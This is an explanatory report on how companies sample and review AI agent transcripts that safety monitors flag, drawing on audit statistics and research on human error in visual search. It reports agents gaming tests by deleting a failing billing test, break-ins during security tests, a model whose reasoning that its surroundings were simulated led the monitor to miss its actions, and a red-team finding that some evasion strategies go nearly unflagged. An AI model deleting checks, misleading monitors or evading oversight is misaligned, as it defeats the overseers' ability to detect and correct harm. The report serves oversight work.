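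The second stage makes the queue short enough for people to read. A filter that dropped 95% of flags at random would leave four or five bad transcripts, so one that leaves 72 bad transcripts must be using information that the monitor did not have or did not use. It may read the whole run where the monitor read one call, or recognise a harmless job that triggers the monitor every night. Running the monitor's model again with the same instructions would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

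The monitor missed 10 of the 100 bad transcripts, and another 18 were among the 9,585 flags that the second stage discarded. People could have found those 18 only by reading discarded flags, so a small random sample of these flags is worth reading, particularly after someone changes the filter.

A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need about ten weeks to finish the 504. In random order, the first 50 would include about seven bad ones. A good ranking would put more of the bad ones near the top, which matters because some of them may record an intrusion that is still going on.

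### Likelihood of error and value of review

The obvious way to rank the queue is by how likely each transcript is to contain a problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue against this. A reviewer may be nearly certain that something is wrong and still be unable to do anything about it, while a less suspicious item may contain a mistake that takes a minute to correct. They propose ranking by

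review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*,

where *r* is the risk that the item is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is how much harm it could do and *q* is the cost of reviewing it.

They tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were correct. The other half contained an error they had added on purpose, such as a wrong number, a reversed direction or an overstated scope. They gave each type of error fixed values for *c* and *h*. A wrong number scored 1.00 for correctability, because the correct number is in the table, and an overstated scope scored 0.09. Every answer took the same effort to review.

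When reviewers could check 144 answers, or 20%, they caught almost the same number of errors with either ranking. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest possible with 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews. But the two rankings selected different errors. A program then corrected every reviewed answer for which the source data allowed a definite correction. It corrected about 43 wrong answers under the risk ranking and about 102 under review value, which left 88.1% and 71.6% of the wrong answers uncorrected.

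The result depends on a narrow idea of value. Ranking by review value left every overstated scope unreviewed, and it did worse than ranking by risk when errors were weighted by severity. An oversight team that used it unchanged would spend its time on small mistakes that are easy to correct. No people took part in the study, and Park and colleagues chose the correctability values themselves, though ranking by review value still came out ahead in 84% of trials when they shifted those values at random by up to 0.3.

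They also tested single answers rather than agent runs, and a reviewer can't correct a run that has already happened. For a transcript, *c* should instead measure what would change if somebody read it now. The reader may be able to restore a file, revoke a credential, warn a victim or discover an unknown fault. The fortieth example of a known bug would get a low *c*, even if its risk score were close to certainty.

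The table gives invented figures for three runs at the login company. The harm scores follow the scale used earlier for weighting random samples.

| Run | Risk *r* | What review could change *c* | Harm *h* | Minutes *q* | Review value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support agent gave a wrong delivery date for a parcel that has since arrived | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Meeting agent assigned a task to the wrong person | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 0.16 |
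| Coding agent deleted a billing test | 0.40 | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

The transcript with the deleted test ranks last by risk but first by review value, even though it takes six times as long to read. Both *c* and *h* are guesses, so the company should use them only to order the queue and should occasionally check whether the transcripts at the top were worth reading.

### Problems that nobody described to the monitor

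The people who write a monitor's instructions have certain problems in mind. For example, the monitor flagged the two cluster deletions, but the next stage screened for something more sinister. With the agents that shared a notebook, the automated scores measured dataset quality, not whether the agents were still looking for new techniques.

thezvi makes a broader version of this complaint. Part of Anthropic's argument that its models are safe is that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Yet Anthropic did not notice the break-ins during its security tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. The reply that the monitoring had not been built for such tests is true, since the April report states that it did not cover most evaluations, but an argument that "we would notice" needs monitoring wherever the trouble might occur.

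Tests of monitors share this weakness, because someone has to imagine the misbehaviour to plant it. Independent testers help by bringing different ideas. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them and considered none as severe as those it already knew about. It also acknowledges that the monitor would catch very few attacks of certain kinds if a model knew about them. It left the details out of the public report so that future models don't learn them from their training data.

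Reviewers' mistakes can make a pipeline miss even more real cases. When Anthropic checked the tasks it uses to train its models, it found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. If a company uses such verdicts to tune its second-stage filter, the filter will start to discard the same kinds of real cases automatically.

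A queue sorted by score will usually put unscored transcripts at the bottom or leave them out, even though their risk is unknown. During the eleven-month failure that The Next Web described, the conversations on Anthropic's contractor platforms had no scores. A company should list unscored transcripts separately and find out why they weren't scored.

### When an agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

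Recorded reasoning often helps a monitor, since an agent may write down that it is about to break a rule. But the reasoning can also describe the situation wrongly, and the monitor may accept that description. Anthropic examined this in September 2026 by running its offline monitor, with the second-stage filter, on the transcripts of three of the break-ins. It also tried the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before the agent carries it out.

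| Model in the incident | Actions flagged when the monitor sees the reasoning | Actions flagged without the reasoning | Actions the auto-mode classifier would block |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | About 50% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% | Not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | Enough to flag the incident | None | 7% |

The monitor would probably have missed that incident because Claude Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. When given only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

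Monitors should see a model's reasoning in some cases. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the tool calls and results, it flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed.

The difference matters even more when the monitor reads only a sample. The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions. If the monitor would flag about 19 of them and reads a random 0.2%, it has less than a 4% chance of reading any of the 19. If it would flag about 940, the chance rises to 85%. In this case, removing the reasoning would have improved detection much more than reading ten times as many actions, which would have raised the chance from 4% to about 32%.

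A company could score each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and rank it by the higher score. A large gap between the scores would also be a reason for a person to review the transcript, because it means the score depends on how the agent explains its actions. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* proposes a similar check for automated graders, in which engineers keep the result of a task fixed, swap the reasoning, and see whether the grade changes. Scoring everything twice roughly doubles the cost and adds false alarms. It is unclear how many, because Anthropic did not publish how often the monitor flags ordinary runs when it isn't given the reasoning.

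Using several different monitors also helps. The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident, but the auto-mode classifier would have blocked two-thirds of that model's actions. The classifier did badly on the internal model's run, which the offline monitor caught. Anthropic plans to make its offline monitor harder to mislead. In the meantime, it runs an additional offline monitor over its internal traffic, with instructions written for incidents like these.

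### What companies should report

GovAI studied what AI companies publish about monitoring their own agents and concluded that outsiders cannot tell how well the monitoring works. It knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything on the subject. Its main criticism of Anthropic is that it reports how often monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a person. The test in which four of five planted transcripts got through is an exception, but it was very small.

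GovAI asks companies to report four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the share of those that the reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks that planted attacks resemble what a real misaligned model would do, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

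Outsiders need all of these because the losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors half of its runs, its monitor catches 90% of the bad ones, the second stage keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they read. The chance of catching a given bad run is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 32%.

Publishing only the monitor's 90% would be very misleading. Anthropic's coverage table partly provides the first of GovAI's figures, but it omits the amount of traffic in each row, so outsiders can't calculate the total share.

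Anthropic has an argument for why a pipeline with gaps may still be good enough. A model inclined to cause serious harm would probably try more than once, and the monitor has to catch it only once. At 32% per attempt, five attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one detection. To support this, Anthropic considers a model that has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is

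*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is highest when *p* = 1/*n* and is then about 37% if *n* is large. So even a model that chose the best possible *p* for attacking exactly once would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time.

More than half of that 63% comes from cases with no attack, so it is less reassuring than it seems. At the same *p*, the model never attacks 37% of the time and attacks at least twice only 26% of the time. When it does attack, it attacks again in only about 42% of cases. thezvi is sceptical of Anthropic's argument because the warning signs may look much like milder misbehaviour that the company already detects and tolerates. Repeated attempts also do less to improve the chance of detection if monitoring misses them for the same reason. For example, an agent that works entirely in unmonitored traffic could act a hundred times without producing a flag.

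GovAI's request for realistic attacks may be the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 96% of transcripts from a standard sabotage test, even though staff had picked them for stealth. It flagged only 72% of passages in which a model had played a misaligned character making high-stakes decisions. In some of the passages it missed, the character considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which Anthropic would have wanted flagged. Nobody knows which set is closer to what a misaligned model would write.

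## Dividing a review budget between risk-based and random selection

A team that can read fifty transcripts a week has to decide how many to take from the top of the risk-ranked queue and how many to draw at random. In the invented pipeline, 100 of the million transcripts were bad, and 72 of those reached the queue. Fifty transcripts from the queue would include about seven bad ones. If the team instead drew all fifty at random from the whole million each week, it would get a bad one about once every 200 weeks.

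People who want to read only high-scoring transcripts can therefore argue that every random one takes time away from a queue in which an intrusion may still be going on. They can add that random reading is a poor way to find what the monitor missed. The other 28 bad transcripts are mixed in with almost a million harmless ones, and a team reading fifty a week at random from that group would need about fourteen years, on average, to find the first. On this view, a company that wants to catch them should spend the time improving the monitor.

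But the company knows about those 28 only because the example is invented. A real company would see 72 problems in its queue and couldn't tell from the queue whether the monitor had missed 28 others or 28,000.

Retraining the monitor can entrench the gap. Suppose a coding agent starts to delete failing tests, and the monitor gives these runs low risk scores because they end with every test passing. Reviewers never read these runs, so they never label one as bad. If the company retrains the monitor on its reviewers' verdicts, the new version is trained only on runs that the old one gave high scores. It may get better at sorting those, but it still has no example of a deleted test.

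Random selection is also hard to evade. An agent or employee who knows how the risk score works may be able to stay below the threshold. In METR's test of Anthropic's pipeline, the monitor that reads inputs flagged roughly 0% of attempts that used the best strategy, but a random draw would have been as likely to pick those transcripts as any others.

Selecting transcripts by monitor score is clearly better than random selection for catching problems the monitor can recognise. Reviewers still need to read some of the remaining transcripts to find out whether the rest are safe to skip.

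### Random audits at the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used both kinds of selection for decades. It chooses returns for many ordinary audits using a score called the Discriminant Function (DIF), which estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed by a significant amount. These audits focus on specific issues. The IRS's National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of returns almost line by line.

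The IRS uses the random audits to train DIF and to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It uses the ordinary audits for neither purpose, so DIF isn't trained on its own selections.

The IRS stopped its random audits under pressure after a 1995 congressional hearing about the burden on taxpayers. Without them, it could no longer update its selection formulas, so it probably audited more honest people and collected less money, according to *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests. The Advocate doesn't put a figure on the loss. By the time the IRS resumed random audits, with about 47,000 returns for the 2001 tax year, its last detailed study dated from the late 1980s, according to *Tax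 Administration*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The random sample has since shrunk. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), it included 12,500 to 14,200 returns a year between 2006 and 2015, and about 4,000 by 2017. The IRS now also scores returns with machine-learning models and divides the 4,000 audits into two parts. It draws the first 1,500 at random from groups based partly on how much a return might reveal about new kinds of error, and every return has some chance of being selected. The other 2,500 are returns for which the models predict a large change in tax. When a backlog forced the IRS to cut the sample for the 2020 tax year, it kept only the 1,500 random audits.

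The IRS learns less about particular groups from smaller samples. The sample once included more than 2,500 claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers, but now includes fewer than 500 a year. To compensate, researchers at the IRS (2022) have tried adding ordinary audits to the risk models, correcting statistically for how the IRS chose them. Such corrections need checking, but GAO reports that, as of May 2025, the IRS had paused work on a process for validating the new sampling models.

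In random audits, examiners also overlook some errors even when they go through a return line by line, and better sampling can't fix this. For 2014 to 2016, they found $145 billion a year in underreporting by individuals, which the IRS raised to $278 billion with a statistical adjustment for what it thinks they missed. If the adjustment is right, the examiners found only about half of the missing money. A company that reads random transcripts should expect to undercount problems too.

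The results also arrive late. The IRS did not publish its estimate for 2014 to 2016 until October 2022. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress that 25 million filers had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay, far more than her colleagues' estimates suggested. She said reliable data on errors would not be available before the deduction expires at the end of 2028. A company has little reason to accept a similar delay, because it can read a transcript on the day of the run.

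### The cost to people who did nothing wrong

A random audit can take up much of an honest person's time, and many people pay an adviser to represent them. The National Taxpayer Advocate calls people selected for these audits "guinea pigs" for the IRS. In 1995 a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for their expenses, but Congress did not adopt it. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) again recommends paying people whose random audits find nothing to correct. McCombs School of Business' *Audits Can Bring Bad News or Benefits to Small Businesses* describes research in which lengthy audits reduced firms' later revenues, although audits also led firms to adopt more efficient tax structures.

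Auditors can reduce the burden by checking less of each return. The Tax Policy Center's *Improving the IRS National Research Program* suggests more intense audits of particular income and deduction items. A company could similarly check only the file deletions in some of its random transcripts, but it would then be much less likely to notice problems nobody had thought of.

The objection that stopped random tax audits is weaker for transcript review, because customers don't have to gather receipts or answer questions. But they do lose some privacy, often without knowing it.

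### Combining the two in one selection

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. Some worked at the IRS, which gave the team the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014. The team treated the audited returns as if they were the whole population. Because they knew what each audit had found, they could calculate how much money any selection method would have recovered and how accurate its estimate of the tax gap would have been.

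For each year, a method could choose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, retrained its model and chose again. All methods selected returns at random for the first two years. Henderson and colleagues repeated the test with 20 different subsets of the data.

Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much each audit would recover. The method can take a few of the highest predictions automatically.
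2. It groups the other returns by predicted amount.
3. For each remaining audit, it picks a group by a weighted lottery that favours high predictions, then picks a return from that group at random.
4. After the audits, it divides each result by that return's chance of selection, much as a company would when it weights transcripts by inclusion probability.

One setting controls how strongly the lottery favours high predictions, and another guarantees every group a minimum chance. The table compares the main results. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and spread is how much they varied between repetitions.

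| Selection method | Money recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for more money | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
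| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered about 95% as much as choosing only the highest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. Random selection recovered less than a third as much. It also audited more honest people, since 319 of every 600 random audits found less than $200, compared with 219 of every 600 audits chosen by highest prediction.

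Henderson and colleagues reject the biased methods for most public uses, but the biased estimates were often closer to the truth. The typical error, which combines bias and spread as the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 19% for highest predictions only, 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, and 10% for the mixed method in the second row. The mixed method used its model to estimate results for every return, including those nobody audited. When they estimated from only its few random audits, the spread rose to 37.4%.

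Unbiased estimates still have an important advantage because averaging reduces their error. Averaging four independent estimates with a spread of 24.5% would halve the spread to about 12%, but a bias of 16% would remain however many estimates one averaged. Henderson and colleagues could measure the bias only because they had the answer for every return. A company with unread transcripts won't know whether its model's estimate is off by 6% or 60%.

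Random selection lost little money in the tax audits, but the loss may be larger with transcripts. Nearly half of the randomly chosen returns led to a change of at least $200, so even a random audit often recovered something. A random transcript almost never contains a serious problem, so a team that reviews transcripts at random misses more of what it could have found. On the other hand, the method that chose only the highest predictions had two years of random audits to learn from. Henderson and colleagues also think the unpredictability of tax data led that method to pick a fairly wide variety of returns by accident, which might not happen in a larger population.

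### Three groups of transcripts

A company can combine risk-based and random selection without a complicated algorithm. If it has a million transcripts and time to review 600, for example, it can group the transcripts by risk score, draw a random sample from every group, and sample a larger share of the high-risk ones.

| Risk group | Transcripts | Reviews | Problems found | Each finding counts as | Estimated problems |
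|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 3.3 | 200 |
| Middle | 49,000 | 200 | 4 | 245 | 980 |
| Low | 950,000 | 100 | 0 | 9,500 | 0 |

As in the sample weighted by possible damage, each finding is weighted by the inverse of its probability of selection, so the 60 findings in the high group represent 60 × 1,000/300 = 200 problems. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, using a method published in 1952. The estimated total is 1,180 problems, or 0.12% of all transcripts.

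The middle group probably holds most of the problems, even though only 2% of its transcripts are bad, because it is 49 times as large as the high group. A team that read only the high group would not have found this out. The figure of 980 is rough because it comes from only four findings, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 2,470.

The estimate for the low group is much more uncertain. Finding no problems in a sample of 100 transcripts gives a 95% upper limit of 2.95% on the problem rate, or about 28,000 problems among 950,000 transcripts. That is nearly 24 times the estimated total for all three groups. It isn't a forecast, but a count that high is consistent with the sample.

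If the company moved 200 reviews from the high group to the low group and still found nothing there, the limit would fall to about 9,400, but the reviewers would probably find 20 problems in the high group instead of 60. If the other 40 are repeats of a known bug, the company loses little by leaving them unread. If any of them might be an intrusion in progress, it should read them first and sample the low group the following week, while it still has the transcripts.

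### Allocating reviews by size and variability

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for the split that gives the most precise estimate of the total. Group *h* should get

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ₖ*S*ₖ

reviews, where *n* is the total number of reviews, *N*ₕ is the size of the group and *S*ₕ is its standard deviation, which measures how much its transcripts differ from one another. The sum covers all the groups. If a share *p* of a group is bad, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is zero when all the transcripts are good or all are bad, since reading one would then reveal the rest, and highest when half are bad.

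Each group adds about *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ to the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the estimated total, so one more review in a group reduces the variance by roughly *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². The company should keep moving reviews to the groups where one more would reduce the variance most, until one more would reduce it equally in every group. At that point *n*ₕ is proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ, which is the rule. If transcripts in some groups take longer to read, the company should also divide each group's *N*ₕ*S*ₕ by the square root of its reading time per transcript.

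The rule can fail when problems are rare. The sample from the low group contained no problems, so the obvious estimate of *p* is zero. That makes *S* zero too, and the rule gives no reviews to the largest and least certain group. The company has to use a plausible guess for *p* instead. The low group gets 340 of the 600 reviews if the company assumes that 0.01% of the group is bad, and 483 if it assumes 0.1%.

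The table compares several ways to divide the 600 reviews, assuming that the estimated rates in the high and middle groups are right and that the low group has almost no problems.

| Allocation | High / middle / low | Problems reviewers would expect to find | Upper limit for the low group if its sample is clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest scores only | 600 / 0 / 0 | 120 | No limit |
| Original split | 300 / 200 / 100 | 64 | 28,000 |
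| 200 reviews moved to the low group | 100 / 200 / 300 | 24 | 9,400 |
| Neyman's rule, assuming 0.01% | 14 / 246 / 340 | 8 | 8,300 |
| Simple random sample | 1 / 29 / 570 | 1 | 5,000 |

Neyman's rule assigns very few reviews to the high group, because the group has only 1,000 transcripts and a rough estimate for it adds little error to the total. This makes sense for measurement, but it would leave nearly all of the 200 known or suspected problems unreviewed. A company that also wants to stop agents doing harm shouldn't use the rule for its whole budget.

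The company can instead reserve a fixed number of random reviews for every group and use the rest on the transcripts with the highest review value. It has to record how it chose each transcript, because the weights apply only to the randomly chosen ones and any transcript it was certain to review counts only as itself.

The first random reviews in a group are the most useful. In the low group, the first 100 cut the upper limit from 950,000 to 28,000. The next 200 bring it to 9,400, and another 200 only to about 5,700. Getting below 1,000 would take about 2,850 clean reviews, more than a year's work for a team that reads fifty a week. In the tax experiment, making about 10% of the selection random cut the bias by more than half. No study has found the best share of random reviews for agent transcripts, but a tenth to a fifth of all reviews seems a sensible start, with a larger share after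 a change to the agents or the monitor.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court case requires them to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents, and the lawyers set aside, unread, those that fall below a threshold. To check the threshold, they can run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents they set aside. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate. Multiplying it by the number of documents set aside gives an estimate of how many relevant ones they missed, and from this they can estimate recall.

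A low elusion rate can be misleading. Suppose the company in the example reads its whole high group, finds all 200 problems there, and discards the other 999,000 transcripts. If the discarded transcripts contain 980 problems, the elusion rate is just under 0.1%, but the company has found only 200 of 1,180 problems, a recall of 17%. A random sample of 300 discarded transcripts would contain no problems about three times in four. That result would still allow for about 9,900 missed problems, which would mean a recall of 2%.

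The test works better if the company divides the discarded pile by score. A random sample of 200 from the middle group would include at least one bad transcript about 98% of the time, because bad transcripts are much more common there than in the pile as a whole. A missed email in a lawsuit often repeats what other emails show, but a missed transcript may be the only record of a break-in, so even a good result is less reassuring here.

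Anthropic has made a similar check on some of its scoring models. It uses Claude models to monitor training runs and to score tests of other Claude models, so it considered whether a scoring model might deliberately cover for the model it was judging. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from these settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, keyword searches or other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores. They saw few important misses by the scoring models and no signs of deliberate tampering.

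This is the right kind of evidence, because a dishonest scoring model couldn't steer people away from those transcripts. But Anthropic did not publish how many transcripts its researchers read or how many they drew at random. If they spent 40 hours at ten minutes per transcript and drew a third at random, they would have read 80 random transcripts. Even if none of the 80 had contained a missed problem, the upper limit on the share of all transcripts with one would be 3.7%. Keyword searches can add examples of particular failures, but they can't lower this limit because most transcripts have no chance of matching the keyword.

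### Changing the allocation as results come in

A team that finds several problems in one agent's transcripts will naturally want to read more of them. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested a formal version of this idea for choosing which tests to run on an agent, not which transcripts to read. Their data came from 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o that handled airline bookings in 70 scenarios. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action.

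The method adapts Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The program keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, starting with every rate from 0% to 100% and narrowing as results come in. Before each trial, it draws one rate at random from each scenario's range, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. It therefore tends to choose scenarios that fail often, and also some it has hardly tried, because their ranges still include high rates. The best version for small budgets also predicts failure rates from facts known in advance, such as whether a task involves a payment.

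With 50 trials, this version of Thompson sampling found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed chooser could have found, compared with 25% when every scenario got equal attention. A much simpler rule found 82%. It chose a scenario at random one time in ten, and otherwise picked the one with the highest impact multiplied by its failure rate so far. At 300 trials the gap was wider, with 90% for Thompson sampling and 82.5% for the simple rule. At 700 trials both had found almost everything.

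In this experiment, about 22 of 50 trials failed when every scenario got equal attention, so the program soon identified the scenarios most likely to fail. A team that reads transcripts, however, may see hundreds of clean ones in a row. The starting range would also be far too pessimistic, since after 20 clean transcripts from one agent, the formula would still put the rate of bad ones at 1 in 22. A company would need to start from a much lower rate, based on its earlier random samples.

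The program will also find more of whatever the company counts as a success. GAO made this point about an IRS pilot that measured success by the money its audits brought in. That measure may not show whether the IRS was finding the returns most likely to be wrong. If a company counts every confirmed flag equally, an adaptive program may send reviewers to the same harmless bug every week.

Adaptive reading also changes each transcript's chance of selection from week to week, often in ways that are hard to calculate, so the company should keep its random sample separate and estimate rates only from that sample. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined, not safe. The same is true of an agent whose transcripts the program has stopped choosing, but reviewers will still see some of that agent's transcripts through the random sample.

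## How people read and judge the selected transcripts

Suppose a monitor has flagged the login run, and the transcript is at the top of a reviewer's list. The reviewer has about half an hour to decide whether the agent did something wrong and who needs to know. AI companies have published little about how their reviewers decide this, so a company that wants a procedure has to assemble one from advice on analysing agent tests and research on similar work, such as screening luggage and reading mammograms.

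### One transcript from flag to verdict

The reviewer should first see the engineer's request, including the instruction to stay inside the login folder, and the agent's permissions. The reviewer should then see the flagged action, which is the deletion of the billing test. Dubois and colleagues note that reading about five turns on either side of a flagged action can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript. Those turns cover all of the login run but very little of a run with 554 tool calls, where the reviewer also needs to search the rest for other deletions and other mentions of billing. The monitor's score and explanation should appear only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.

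"Is this suspicious?" is a poor question because two careful people can understand it differently. Dubois and colleagues advise turning broad questions into signals that a reader can point to, and defining each possible answer with examples. For the login run, the question could be "Did the agent change anything outside the folders its instructions named, and if so, on which line?" A second, open question should cover anything else that looked wrong.

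People usually need to revise their definitions once they start reading transcripts. Dubois and colleagues wanted to count how often agents refused to attempt security exercises, and began by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". When they read the transcripts by hand, they found clear refusals that contained none of these words. In a later check, they found agents that gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal. A company that changes a definition should also rejudge some older transcripts, or its figures from before and after the change won't be comparable.

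The reviewer needs more choices than "problem" and "no problem":

| Verdict | When it applies | Who gets the transcript next |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent problem | Harm may be continuing, or someone outside needs a warning | Incident staff, at once |
| Confirmed problem | The agent broke a stated limit, but nothing suggests continuing harm | The team responsible for the agent or the damaged system |
| Cannot tell | The answer depends on missing logs or specialist knowledge | A named person, with a deadline |
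| Different problem | Something is wrong that the question did not cover | Whoever maintains the monitor and the definitions |
| No problem | The reviewer can cite a permitted reason for dismissal | The archive, with some going to a second reader |

The login run is a confirmed problem, and the billing team should hear about it that day because the deleted test may have been guarding against a real fault. The reviewer doesn't have to settle whether the agent ignored the instruction or never received it, which would take other records. A reviewer who tries to judge the cause first may excuse the action because the agent's reasoning sounds innocent. The transcript should also get a tag that exempts it from routine deletion.

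Each transcript marked "cannot tell" needs a person responsible for resolving it and a deadline. Otherwise, busy reviewers will be tempted to dismiss doubtful cases, because dismissal is the only verdict that creates no further work.

### Reading the text or a summary

Most reviewers of long runs will see a model's summary before any of the transcript. The scanner in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning, is a typical example. It returns a label, a confidence rating, one-sentence summaries of the reasoning and the answer, a description of any mismatch and a brief justification, all of which a person can read in under a minute.

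The scanner would probably label the login run "consistent". The agent reasoned that the test was out of date, deleted it, and reported that all tests passed. The scanner's instructions exclude judging whether the reasoning is factually correct. That is sensible for its purpose, but a hurried reviewer could easily take "consistent" to mean "fine".

A general summary might read: "The agent fixed the login bug, removed an outdated billing test and confirmed that all tests pass." It omits the limit on where the agent could work, so the deletion looks like tidying up. It also presents as fact the agent's opinion that the test was outdated. Summaries of the Mythos 5 attack could have misled readers in the same way by repeating the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated.

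Dubois and colleagues found that scanners also sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and recommend making them cite the relevant lines. Transect, the tool that Pilditch and colleagues built, links each part of its account of a run to the source text. It also combines a model's judgements with facts extracted directly from the record, such as the operator's messages and the points where the software compressed the agent's earlier context. Those extracted facts would be valuable in a longer version of the login run, since compression can remove an instruction.

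A reviewer can use a summary's links to check its claims, but not to find what it left out. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the beginning and end of each transcript to cover more of them quickly, but a reviewer who does this can also miss important events. In the login run, the reviewer would see the engineer's limit and the cheerful closing message but miss the deletion between them.

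Better displays may save time without improving judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Their new display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

Reviewers can reasonably use a summary to find the decisive passage, but they should read the original instructions, the flagged action and its result before dismissing a flag. The company can also have someone read a few runs in full each month, without the summaries, and compare those verdicts with the ones reached using summaries. This helps estimate how often the summaries omit something that matters.

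### How often readers miss rare problems

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in a simplified baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), by Wolfe and colleagues, found that professional training didn't remove the effect.

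Experienced doctors also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

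Wolfe and colleagues concluded from further experiments in 2007 that people perceive rare targets about as well as common ones, but demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare one. This is sensible if most alarms are false and a miss does little harm.

In the invented pipeline from earlier, about 14% of the transcripts that reach reviewers are bad, compared with 0.01% of all transcripts. The effect should therefore be much worse for randomly chosen transcripts than for those in the ranked queue. This is awkward because companies rely on the random sample to estimate how much the monitor misses.

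Rarity may cause fewer misses in transcripts than in pictures. A volunteer takes a second or two over a picture and may press "no" by reflex. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that most of the effect of rarity vanished when people could correct their previous answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) still found many misses with harder baggage images, even when people could correct themselves. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a transcript has plenty of time to reconsider, but can still get used to deciding that nothing is wrong.

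People who supervise AI agents directly can also be too trusting. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. They readily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Unlike these participants, transcript reviewers see the agent's work only afterwards, but they read the same sort of fluent explanation.

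### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic trains its models partly in environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. A faulty environment may give full marks to a model that cheats. Automated monitors flag possible faults like this, and a person then decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them.

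In April it froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before use in training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags, but it did not say how many or why. In response, it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expected to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise.

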